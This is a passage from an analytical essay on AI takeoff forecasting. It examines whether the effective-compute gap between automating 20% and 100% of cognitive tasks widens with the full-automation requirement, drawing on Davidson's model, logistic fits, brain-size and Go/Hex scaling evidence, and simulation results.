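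These results assume that the subtasks are evenly spaced. The gap now consists entirely of the hardest 11 subtasks, so a long tail can keep it wide. On the Pareto curve with λ = 0.5, AI reaches 89% of subtasks at 1.9 OOMs above the easiest one and 99% at 4 OOMs. The gap is then 2.1 OOMs, which is about half of those 4 OOMs, compared with 11% under even spacing. If the forecaster is uncertain only about the last subtask, the slope is still 1, with or without the barrier.

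How long takeoff lasts also affects how much the barriers matter. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that if crossing the gap took many decades, organisations would have more time to rearrange their work so AI could do parts of it. AI would then pass 20% at a lower level of compute, which widens the gap. He expected even a large gap to be crossed in less than 20 years, so he thought the barriers would still matter. But if a higher full-automation requirement goes with slower progress, this effect would add a modest positive link between the requirement and the gap.

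Software development suggests that 80 out of 90 is too strict, at least for some jobs. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He thought AI would need to make them roughly 20 times as fast before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Engineers are therefore getting a lot from partial automation well before AI can do the whole job. If organisations in the toy case could start using AI at 45 subtasks out of 90, partial automation would begin at about the 50th subtask and the gap would be half the spread.

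### Curves for AI research

Two newer models use S-shaped curves and apply them to AI research instead of all cognitive work. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses a logistic curve:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v(E − M)))

E is the natural logarithm of effective compute, M is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so 99% stands in for full automation. The gap from 20% to 99% is 2.6 ÷ v OOMs. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which implies a gap of 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs.

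M doesn't appear in the expression for the gap. Raising M moves the whole curve to higher compute without changing its width, so the formula alone seems to imply a slope of 0. But Kwa derives M from v and his estimate that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026.

The curve therefore has to pass through a known point, so a gentler curve puts 99% automation further away. If the share in January 2026 was 25%, raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 moves 99% automation from 3.7 to 10.4 OOMs away. The gap between 20% and 99% widens from 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs, which is 1.05 OOMs for each OOM added to the requirement. The gap grows slightly faster than the requirement because AI has already passed 20% in this model, and a gentler curve moves that point further into the past.

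Fitting the same logistic curve through 10%, the starting share in *GATE*, makes the gap 0.88 of the distance to 99% automation. This is much more than 0.55 because that curve has no long flat part before it starts to rise.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) rejects comparisons with the brain as a basis for the full-automation requirement. It instead extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. It then fits a curve that matches how much AI speeds up coding today and reaches 100% automation at that requirement. Because the curve must still match today's speedup, lowering the requirement makes it steeper and narrows the gap, much as in *GATE*. This again results from how the forecasters fit the curve, not from evidence that the compute requirements for partial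 and full automation rise and fall together.

In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a method that works in the other direction. The user enters today's coding speedup and its growth rate, and reads the full requirement off the curve. In a simplified version, the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speedup minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

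The same method gives a rough gap for coding. If automated tasks take no time, as METR assumes for simplicity, automating 20% of the work gives a speedup of 1.25. The speedup minus 1 has to grow from 0.25 to 19, which takes 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 5 months and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap is 2.7 OOMs. If a doubling takes only 3.5 months, the gap is 1.9 OOMs and the full-automation requirement is lower too. This is the argument that each OOM has a larger effect, but here forecasters can measure the rate instead of assuming it.

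The measurements are still poor. In one survey of Anthropic's employees, heavy users of the company's coding tool reported a median speedup of 1.25. In another survey seven months later, the geometric mean was 4. The AI Futures Project thinks the employees probably overestimate the benefit. It adjusted the trend for an unusually capable model and got 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo then lengthened to 5, partly in deference to other researchers.

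The top of the curve is even less certain. The AI Futures Project lets its logistic curve level off above 100%, because otherwise there would always be some coding tasks that AI couldn't do. The default ceiling is 105%, which METR calls somewhat arbitrary. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, lowering the ceiling to 101% raises the full requirement by 2 OOMs but moves the 20% point by less than 0.1. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore produces a slope of almost 1, as does uncertainty about the hardest tasks in Korinek and Suh's framework.

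Both models cover a single field where most work happens on computers and many tasks are similar. Cognitive tasks across the whole economy vary much more, so their automation curve probably has a longer tail, and the curve's 20% point probably depends less on where the tail ends.

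## What do measurements of humans, animals and AI systems say?

The best case for a gap that doesn't depend on the full-automation requirement comes from evidence about the size of the gap itself. Brains, Go programs and language models all give some idea of how much ability changes with compute. If that evidence suggests that 20% and full automation are about 4 OOMs apart, a forecaster can use that figure whether full automation takes 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP.

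Comparisons between brains fit this reasoning best because they use only ratios. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a standard median estimate for the human brain, but the true figure is unknown. If it is 10¹², any estimate of the full requirement that relies on it falls by at least 3 orders of magnitude. But a brain ten times larger than another is still ten times larger, so the gap stays the same.

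### Brain size

Davidson spent a few hours in 2022 reading studies of brain size and IQ, and concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points. He guessed that this would be enough to cross the gap between partial and full automation, because someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks and someone with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of them.

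He converted brain size into training compute by assuming that AI gains as much from a larger model as people do from a larger brain. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute, which gives a gap of 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much compute for lifetime learning, which gives 1 OOM. Using a range of 70 to 125 IQ points instead halves either figure, so the gap could be as small as 0.5 OOMs.

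*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the standard deviation (SD) of human brain volume at about 12%. A tenfold difference is about 20 SDs, far outside the range the studies covered. The correlation may also overstate the effect of size itself. Ageing shrinks brains but also lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better. If so, the gap is wider than the calculation suggests. However, in a study of 94 people that Davidson found, larger brains had fewer neurons per unit of volume. That would mean 10% more computation adds 5.8 IQ points, which would shrink the estimated gap from 2 OOMs to about 1.6.

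His comparison with chimpanzees gives a similar answer. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and he allowed another factor of three for better "software". That makes humans roughly ten times ahead, or 1–2 OOMs in training compute. This would be the gap only if a chimpanzee could do about 20% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson also tried rats. Their brains are 2 OOMs smaller than ours, or 3 with an allowance for software, and the gap is 4.5 OOMs if training compute follows lifetime learning and 6 if data grows with model size. He thought it wasn't crazy that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if someone had bred them for it, but he found the chimpanzee more plausible. Using rats instead of chimpanzees changes the gap by several OOMs, and the choice between them rests only on a guess about what work each could do.

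### Go and language models

Measuring AI systems directly avoids having to compare biological learning with machine learning, and Go programs are rated on the same scale as human players. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of winning, and a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. According to Davidson, an intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 points apart, and each doubling of training compute added 300–700 points to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Crossing the human range therefore takes 4–9 doublings, or about 1–3 OOMs. Because intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play, he also tried starting just below professional level. The remaining 1,400 points take about 0.5–1.5 OOMs.

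The range can look even narrower within a single training run. Redwood Research read off a graph that one version of AlphaGo Zero, a later program, rose from 2,400 Elo after 15 hours of training to 4,000 after 40 hours, by which point it had used 2.7 times as much compute (0.4 OOMs more). But comparing two points in the same run can overstate the rate of progress, because the model may be the wrong size for the shorter training time and because developers reduce the size of its updates towards the end. The final version had a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

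For language models, Davidson relied on his impressions. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute, and guessed that AI able to do 20% of language-based tasks would need two more steps of that size to do them all. That makes 5 OOMs, which he cut to 4 because newer training methods gain more capability from each OOM. He worried that people are bad at judging differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves.

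Developers have since taken roughly two more steps. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the frontier is now probably near 10²⁸ in the same units. AI still can't do all language-based work, so if the 5 OOMs are right, GPT-3 must have been able to do less than 20% of it. Hardly anyone would have claimed it could do more, so this is only very weak evidence for the guess.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden estimated how much compute language models would need to reach higher test scores. He took the published results of eight models of different sizes from the GPT-3 project and grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the maximum. Then he plotted the scores against how well each model predicted text and extended the trends. He used scaling laws to work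 out the model size and data needed for each future score, and calculated the compute from these.

The first category passes 90% about 4 orders of magnitude before the last if the trends are straight lines, and about 5 before if they are S-shaped curves. Both versions leave out ANLI, a test of logical inference on which scores had barely begun to rise even with the largest GPT-3 model. The straight-line version also leaves out arithmetic and unscrambling words, where models made no progress at first and then improved very fast.

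Davidson adjusted these 4–5 OOMs in three steps. He dropped text completion, which is almost the same task that GPT models train on, and got about 4. He subtracted 1 more OOM because of the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that training data should grow in proportion to model size. Finally, he added 2 OOMs because paid work varies far more than language benchmarks do, which brought the total back to 5.

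The second adjustment is a problem for using these estimates as evidence of independence. In a comment on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a reader compared the old and new scaling laws by eye and concluded that performance which had seemed to need 10²⁷ FLOP needed only 10²⁵. Davidson narrowed the gap by 1 OOM because of the same finding that put this distant level of performance 2 OOMs closer. Some of this is a change of units, since a better training method counts as a better algorithm. But a forecaster could equally discover that ability had always risen faster with compute than they thought, and would then have to shorten every distance on the scale.

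### How much ability does one OOM buy?

Redwood Research estimates this rate directly, in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. GPT-4, which had about 1–1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about 1 SD in programming contests and on a mathematics competition, and each probably used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as the one before. Redwood Research therefore estimates about 1 SD per OOM for AI, "with big error bars". Its estimate from human brain size is 2–6 SDs per OOM.

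The size of the gap depends heavily on the rate chosen. An IQ range of 110 points is 7.3 standard deviations (SDs), so Davidson's 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) imply 3.7 SDs per OOM.

| Range of ability | At 3.7 SDs per OOM (Davidson's brain estimate) | At 1 SD per OOM (recent AI) |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 45 to 155 | 2 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs |
| IQ 70 to 125 | 1 OOM | 3.7 OOMs |

The right-hand column mixes two scales, because an SD among people who take a law school test differs from an SD among the general public. Test-takers probably vary less than the public, in which case each OOM is worth fewer IQ points and the gap is even wider. Redwood Research gives the AI results more weight than the brain results, though it expects AI's rate to move towards the brain's as AI becomes strongly superhuman. For crossing the human range, the rate for recent AI seems the better guide, and it gives little support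 for gaps of 1 or 2 OOMs.

As with the GPT-sized steps discussed earlier, a forecaster who doubles this rate must halve both the gap and the distance to full automation. The slope is 0 only if the forecaster estimates the full requirement in a way that doesn't depend on the rate, such as from the brain's total computation.

### Uneven skills

All the brain comparisons assume that a less capable worker is less capable at everything, which describes AI poorly. Davidson points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Astral Codex Ten notes that weak and strong human thinkers differ by less than 1 OOM in brain size, but that language models could already write coherent, well-spelled essays that many people couldn't, while failing at most jobs.

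Besides the differences in feedback, reliability and available examples described earlier, tasks differ in how easily their results can be checked. Checking whether a business strategy was wise is hard, while checking whether a program runs is easy. Some skills can also be practised in simulation but don't carry over well to the physical world. Each of these differences can make some tasks possible to automate much earlier than others, which widens the gap.

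Davidson knew that his calculations left this out and raised his best guesses to allow for it.

| Comparison | Gap from the calculation (OOMs) | Davidson's best guess (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and IQ | 0.5–2 | 2–3 |
| Chimpanzees and humans | 1–2 | 3, for both animals |
| Rats and humans | 4.5–6 | 3, for both animals |
| Go | 1–3 | 5, with GPT |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 4–5 | 5, with Go |
| Language benchmarks | 3–5 | 5 |

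The 2 OOMs that he added for the variety of paid work make up 40% of his final figure for benchmarks. He had no data for that number and couldn't have got any from benchmarks, because a set of tests chosen for similar difficulty makes the gap look narrow. Finnveden had noticed that GPT-3's progress was surprisingly similar across categories, and put this down partly to selection, because researchers choose tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. Many tests also leave out the questions that an earlier model got right. For ANLI, workers wrote questions specifically to fool a model, then did it again after the model had trained on the earlier ones.

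The calculations behind these estimates don't use the full-automation requirement, but the allowance for uneven skills may still depend on it. That allowance is an estimate of the differences between domains, which Davidson thought mattered more when the requirement was high. A forecaster who accepts both points should keep the calculated part of the gap fixed and let the allowance grow with the requirement.

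### Do harder domains have wider ranges?

Full automation has only one true compute requirement, so nobody can observe how the gap would change if the requirement were higher. But individual domains have their own requirements. If harder problems spread out the compute requirements for all levels of ability, AI should need more orders of magnitude of compute to get from weak to top performance in domains where top performance takes more compute.

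The longest records are measured in years. The research group AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at draughts. Go programs also took over 30 years, passing human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). StarCraft programs took about 21 years to reach a high professional level (Korzekwa 2020). Programs took about as long to cross the range of human performance in draughts as in Go, although they mastered draughts more than 20 years earlier and on much weaker computers.

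AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three more to reach that of a trained one. Practice presumably helps people less at naming objects in photographs than at playing Go, so the human range is narrower for reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is for machines.

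Years are a poor substitute for compute. For most of this period, people wrote game programs by hand, so there was no training compute to measure. Crossing the human range in Go took over 30 years with handwritten programs, but AlphaGo's successors then crossed most of it within a few OOMs of compute, so the width of a range depends on the method as well as the game. Chess has the same problem, since many of its strongest historical programs owed little to training. Chess also shows how arbitrary the top of a human range can be. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that chess engines may keep improving over many OOMs, long after they can beat any human.

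The closest thing to a controlled experiment uses Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on boards of different sizes. Larger boards made the game harder without changing the rules or the algorithm. Jones could calculate the compute needed from board size and desired level of play, and found no sudden jumps as either increased.

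In Hex, Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the rate was the same on every board. A given improvement in Elo therefore took the same number of OOMs of compute on a large board as on a small one, although the large board needed more compute overall. The slope is 0 for a fixed range of skill, but it could still be positive for the whole range from random to perfect play if larger boards allow more levels of skill in between. Jones warned that the pattern might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

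Other games have different rates. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculated that playing strength in small-board Hex grows as roughly the 1.3th power of training compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of winning by about 20, a gain of about 520 Elo points. They found significantly smaller exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, another game about getting pieces in a row. AlphaGo's 300–700 points per doubling amount to 1,000–2,300 per tenfold increase.

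| Game | Elo gained per OOM | OOMs needed to gain 1,400 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | Under 520 | Over 2.7 |
| Hex, small boards | About 520 | 2.7 |
| Go | 1,000–2,300 | 0.6–1.4 |

Go is by far the hardest of these games and has the narrowest range, the opposite of what stretching predicts. The comparison is too loose to establish that harder games have narrower ranges, because different teams trained the programs with different methods, Davidson read the AlphaGo figures off graphs, and Connect Four may not have 1,400 points of skill between a professional and perfect play. Still, if harder games strongly tended to have wider ranges, these figures should show some sign of it.

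Mathematics and programming add little evidence for either side. OpenAI's reasoning models gained about 1 SD per OOM in both mathematics and programming contests, so the two ranges look about equally wide, but the models tested in each were also much the same. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 varied almost fourfold between exams, partly because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on some of them. Two models are too few to show which exams would have taken the most compute to master.

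Even if every domain's range had the same width, the gap for the whole economy could grow with the full requirement, as it does in Korinek and Suh's framework when only the hardest tasks are uncertain. If AI reaches 20% of all tasks while automating an easy domain, moving a hard domain's range up by 4 OOMs widens the gap by 4 OOMs without widening either domain's range. The results from Hex and Go therefore count against the idea that a high requirement stretches the whole automation curve, but not against the gap growing with the requirement because of the hardest domains alone, which is also where uneven skills matter most.

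### From success rates to compute

Much of the recent evidence on uneven skills comes from AI companies' own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finished research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, they succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

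AI's programming ability is uneven in outside tests too. In MirrorCode, a benchmark described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), AI has to rebuild an existing program after seeing only its outputs for given inputs. AI completed some tasks that would take a person about a week, but struggled with a library for authenticating email, a tool that checks Python code and part of a mathematics package.

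Converting the difference between 79% and 25% into OOMs requires knowing how fast success rises with compute, and that rate may differ between the two tasks. OpenAI's other figures allow a rough estimate. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold, respectively, in those seven months. The odds of success at monitoring are 11 times those for serving code, so at the same pace serving code would take 13–16 months to reach monitoring's current success rate. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as estimated earlier for recent models, the gap between the two tasks is 1.1–1.4 OOMs.

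But suppose that serving code improves at half that pace, measured the same way, and that AI counts as able to do a task once it succeeds 95% of the time.

| Pace for serving code | Monitoring reaches 95% after | Serving code reaches 95% after | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for other tasks | 9–11 months | 22–27 months | 1.1–1.4 OOMs |
| Half as fast | 9–11 months | 44–54 months | 3.0–3.7 OOMs |

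Today's success rates are the same in both rows, but the spread in compute is nearly three times as wide in the second. If success at serving code levelled off at 80%, no amount of compute along this curve would be enough.

Even the first row uses figures that OpenAI didn't intend for this purpose. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the improvement since March is not purely an improvement in ability. Some of it may also come from better tools around the models. Researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, so the figures would leave out the hardest work. Both tasks belong to AI research at a single company, where the spread must be far smaller than across the economy.

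*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, found that frontier agents still struggled with open-ended research, which suggests what might lie beyond delegated tasks. The paper describes these results as tentative and reports plans to test a larger sample.

Another way to measure the spread is to compare benchmark tasks with everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The lengths he derived from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's, a gap of 1.5–1.6 OOMs. METR's time horizons implied that each OOM of task length came with 0.9–2.0 OOMs of effective compute, so everyday work at these companies would be about 1.4–3.2 OOMs of effective compute behind benchmark tasks of the same length. Like the last conversion,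 this one has the weakness of assuming that performance on everyday work improves with compute as fast as benchmark scores do.

Naam's data suggest that messy work will take longer to automate than benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the task length in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly than benchmark trends would predict. A forecaster who takes this seriously should raise their estimate of the compute required for full automation. If they also think AI will pass 20% automation mostly on tidier tasks, they should widen the gap between 20% and full automation by nearly as much.

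## How much does the answer change takeoff forecasts?

Suppose a forecaster lowers the full-automation requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. If the gap is 4 OOMs at both requirements, takeoff takes 8 years at both. If the gap at 10³⁰ is only 2.5 OOMs, the middle of Davidson's range, takeoff takes 5 years. Linking the gap to the requirement shortens the forecast takeoff by 3 years, or 38%.

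The percentage difference is the same at any constant growth rate, but the difference in years depends on the rate. At 1 OOM a year, roughly the recent pace, the two gaps take 4 years and 2.5 years to cross, so the link changes the forecast by only 1.5 years.

The growth rate may also depend on the requirement, as it does in Davidson's model.

### The share of the world's chips

The figure of 0.5 OOMs a year is Davidson's average of two growth rates. He expects investment to surge at a point he calls "wake-up", when AI can readily do about 6% of cognitive tasks and investors see what it is worth. Developers can then quickly raise the share of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run, so effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year and comes only from more chips, better chips and better algorithms. In 2023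 he estimated that the share could still rise by 3–4 OOMs, but that by 2030 it would have room to rise by only 1–2 OOMs.

The table applies Davidson's two speeds to both gaps. The rising share adds 0.3 OOMs a year until it reaches its limit. If full automation is easy, AI reaches 20% automation early, while the share is still small.

| Room left to raise the share when AI reaches 20% | Takeoff if the gap is 4 OOMs | Takeoff if the gap is 2.5 OOMs |
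|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 OOM | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 OOMs or more | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |

If a high requirement leaves 1 OOM of room and a low one leaves 2, lowering the requirement shortens the takeoff forecast from 7.5 years to 5.7, even with the gap fixed at 4 OOMs. A lower requirement therefore implies both earlier arrival and faster takeoff, even if the gap doesn't depend on the requirement. If the gap also narrows to 2.5 OOMs, the forecast falls to 3.6 years.

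The two effects overlap, so how much each one shortens takeoff depends on which is applied first. If the gap is narrowed first, takeoff shortens by 3.7 years. Adding room to raise the share then shortens it by only another 0.2 years, because takeoff ends before developers can use most of that room. In Davidson's simulations, the takeoffs that last less than a year mostly combine a small gap with a lot of room to raise the share. Having research largely automated by the start of takeoff also contributes to these short takeoffs.

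Developers have since used up some of this room. The largest known training run grew about 170-fold between 2022 and 2025. Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, and FLOP per dollar to double about as fast at first. Together, these explain only a factor of four. On those assumptions, the other factor of about 40 came from using a larger share of the world's AI chips, which leaves 1.4–2.4 of his original 3–4 OOMs. If chip production grew faster than he expected, more room remains.

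At very low requirements, a shortage of computers to run the AI has the opposite effect. Davidson thought that if the requirement were below about 10²⁸ FLOP, there might not be enough computers for AI to speed up research much after full automation becomes technically possible.

### What the simulations found

These calculations leave out AI's own contribution to research. At a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson's full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years without that contribution and about 5 years with it. The 12-year figure is higher than the 8 years from his simple calculation because the full model includes more bottlenecks.

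Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP, and repeated them with a median of about 10³¹. The takeoff times cover only the runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Result | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
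| Takeoff for AI research tasks only, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Date of full automation, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Date of full automation, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |

Lowering the full-automation requirement by 5 orders of magnitude shortened the median takeoff by 41% and brought full automation almost ten years closer. The forecast dates are now badly outdated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting newer trends into models of this kind moves the central estimate from around 2040 to around 2030.

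In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the page of results for the main set of runs, the median takeoff from 20% to full automation is 2.9 years, but the median dates for those two milestones, 2038.3 and 2043.3, are five years apart. The figures differ because the run with the median date for one milestone need not have the median date for the other, and a minority of very long takeoffs widens the gap between the median dates. The mean takeoff is 5.1 years.

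A low requirement both narrows the gap and leaves more room to raise the chip share, and both effects contribute to the drop from 2.9 to 1.7 years. But Davidson's correlation between the requirement and the gap probably contributes very little. It is a rank correlation, so it pairs the lowest requirements in a set of runs with the narrowest gaps in that set. He describes changing only the distribution of requirements for the second set, so the gaps in both sets presumably had a median of 4 OOMs until the simulation redrew the impossible combinations. Redrawing would have narrowed the gaps more in the second set.

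The comparison therefore includes the evidential link but omits most of the structural one. A forecaster who believes that a low compute requirement for full automation also means a narrow gap for structural reasons should lower the whole distribution of gaps along with the requirements, and would get a median takeoff below 1.7 years.

Takeoff for AI research tasks shortened by only 14%, and its 10th percentile rose slightly, from 1.6 years to 1.7. A narrower gap should shorten both kinds of takeoff, so something else must have offset this effect for research. One possible cause is the shortage of computers at low requirements.

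A run with the correlation switched off would show how much it matters within each set. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website where the results appear. The site lists four analyses: the two sets of simulations, a ranking of the inputs by importance and a comparison of timelines. None is presented as a run without the correlation. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model, so an outside group probably hasn't done such a run either.

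The best substitute is Davidson's account of how his takeoff estimate fell from 5 years to 3. Redrawing narrowed the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff by about a year, to about 4, although rounding makes this imprecise. Letting AI research be easier to automate than other work then shortened it to about 3. If takeoff time is proportional to the gap, each OOM adds about 1.2 years, and a gap of 2.5 OOMs instead of 4 would cut a 5-year takeoff to a little over 3.

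Davidson also gave his own probabilities in the draft-stage post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. They allow for delays and sudden jumps in ability that the model leaves out.

| Length of takeoff | Probability if the median requirement is 10³⁶ | Probability if it is 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

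The takeoff forecasts change less than a 100,000-fold drop in the requirement would suggest. Even with a requirement of 10³⁶, he thought a takeoff of under a year was fairly likely, partly because AI could cross a wide gap in one sudden jump.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

A wider gap means a longer takeoff, but if the full-automation requirement stays the same, it also means that AI reaches 20% automation sooner. AI then starts to speed up research and attract investment earlier, so full automation arrives earlier too.

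Write v₁ for the growth of effective compute before AI reaches 20%, and v₂ for its growth afterwards, both in OOMs per year. Then:

years until full automation = (T − F − G) ÷ v₁ + G ÷ v₂

Widening the gap moves part of the distance from the slow stretch to the fast one. In the same post, Davidson reports that shortening takeoff by two years, with the full requirement unchanged, delays full automation by three. The formula gives this result if v₂ is 2.5 times v₁, the same factor by which he found AI automation speeds up takeoff. Progress that takes two years with AI's help takes five without it, so full automation arrives three years later.

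The table starts from the 2022 frontier of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses growth rates of 0.5 OOMs a year before 20% automation and 1.25 OOMs a year afterwards. It compares a constant gap of 4 OOMs with Davidson's estimates of the gap for each full-automation requirement.

| Full requirement (FLOP) | Gap (OOMs) | Years until 20% | Takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 4 | 3 | 3.2 years | 6.2 |
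| 10³⁰ | 2.5 | 6 | 2 years | 8 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 15 | 3.2 years | 18.2 |
| 10³⁸ | 4 | 19 | 3.2 years | 22.2 |
| 10³⁸ | 5.5 | 16 | 4.4 years | 20.4 |

If the gap is always 4, lowering the requirement from 10³⁸ to 10³⁰ brings full automation forward by 16 years and leaves the length of takeoff unchanged. If the gap follows Davidson's estimates, the same change brings full automation forward by only 12.4 years but shortens takeoff by more than half. So if the gap grows with the requirement, forecasters who assume different requirements will disagree more about how long takeoff lasts, and less about when full automation arrives, than they would if the gap were constant.

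Davidson's comparison with Cotra's forecasts shows a similar narrowing of dates. For requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ and gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOMs, his model puts full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050. Cotra's method gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for AI that transforms the economy. His dates span 12 years, compared with 19 for hers, partly because the wide gap at the highest requirement gives AI that falls far short of full automation longer to speed up research. He also assumes faster growth in spending, so the difference can't be attributed to the gap alone.

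He concluded that probably only a high requirement combined with a narrow gap could delay full automation past 2060. If high requirements tend to come with wide gaps, that combination is unlikely.

### A criticism of the model's easiest tasks

One critic who examined the simulation's code found that the gap affects the date partly through an assumption users may not notice. The user enters the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, and the code calculates the others from the gap. It sets the requirement for 5% of tasks below the 20% requirement by about 0.36 of the gap, and the requirement for the first tasks below it by half the gap. The next table shows the effect of raising the full requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ while keeping the 20% requirement at 10³².

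| Share of tasks | Requirement if the gap is 4 OOMs | Requirement if the gap is 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸·⁵ |
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks also lowered it for the easiest ones. The requirement for 6% of tasks, which triggers wake-up, falls by about one order of magnitude, and the critic found that wake-up came about 2.5 years sooner. It is strange that learning that the hardest tasks need more reinforcement learning, for example, would reduce the compute needed for the easiest tasks.

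The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depend on the gap, and compared the new version with the original. The second change below is a hypothetical in which a trick takes AI from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating 100% with almost no extra compute.

| Change from Davidson's best guess, with 20% fixed at 10³² | Original code | Critic's version |
|---|---|---|
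| Full requirement rises to 10³⁹ | Wake-up about 2.5 years earlier; takeoff about 8.6 years | Wake-up unchanged; takeoff 11 years |
| Full requirement falls to about 10³² | Wake-up 3 years later; full automation just over 1 year sooner | Wake-up unchanged; full automation 3.4 years sooner |

In the original code, lowering the full-automation requirement by a factor of 10,000 brings full automation forward by little more than a year, because the easy tasks become harder at the same time. Anyone who uses this code to test a slope of 1, where the 20% requirement stays fixed and the gap changes by the full amount of the revision, will therefore underestimate how much the date of full automation changes. The code also understates how much takeoff lengthens when the full-automation requirement rises to 10³⁹, but when the requirement falls to about 10³², the two versions of the code give almost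 the same takeoff time.

Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below it too. This is the same idea as the constant fraction in *GATE*, applied to the other end of the curve. It is reasonable if the forecaster is unsure how spread out tasks are in general, but not if the forecaster is unsure only about a few very hard tasks, since those are little evidence about the easiest ones. The structural arguments for a positive slope mostly concern the hardest tasks, so the critic's version fits those arguments better.

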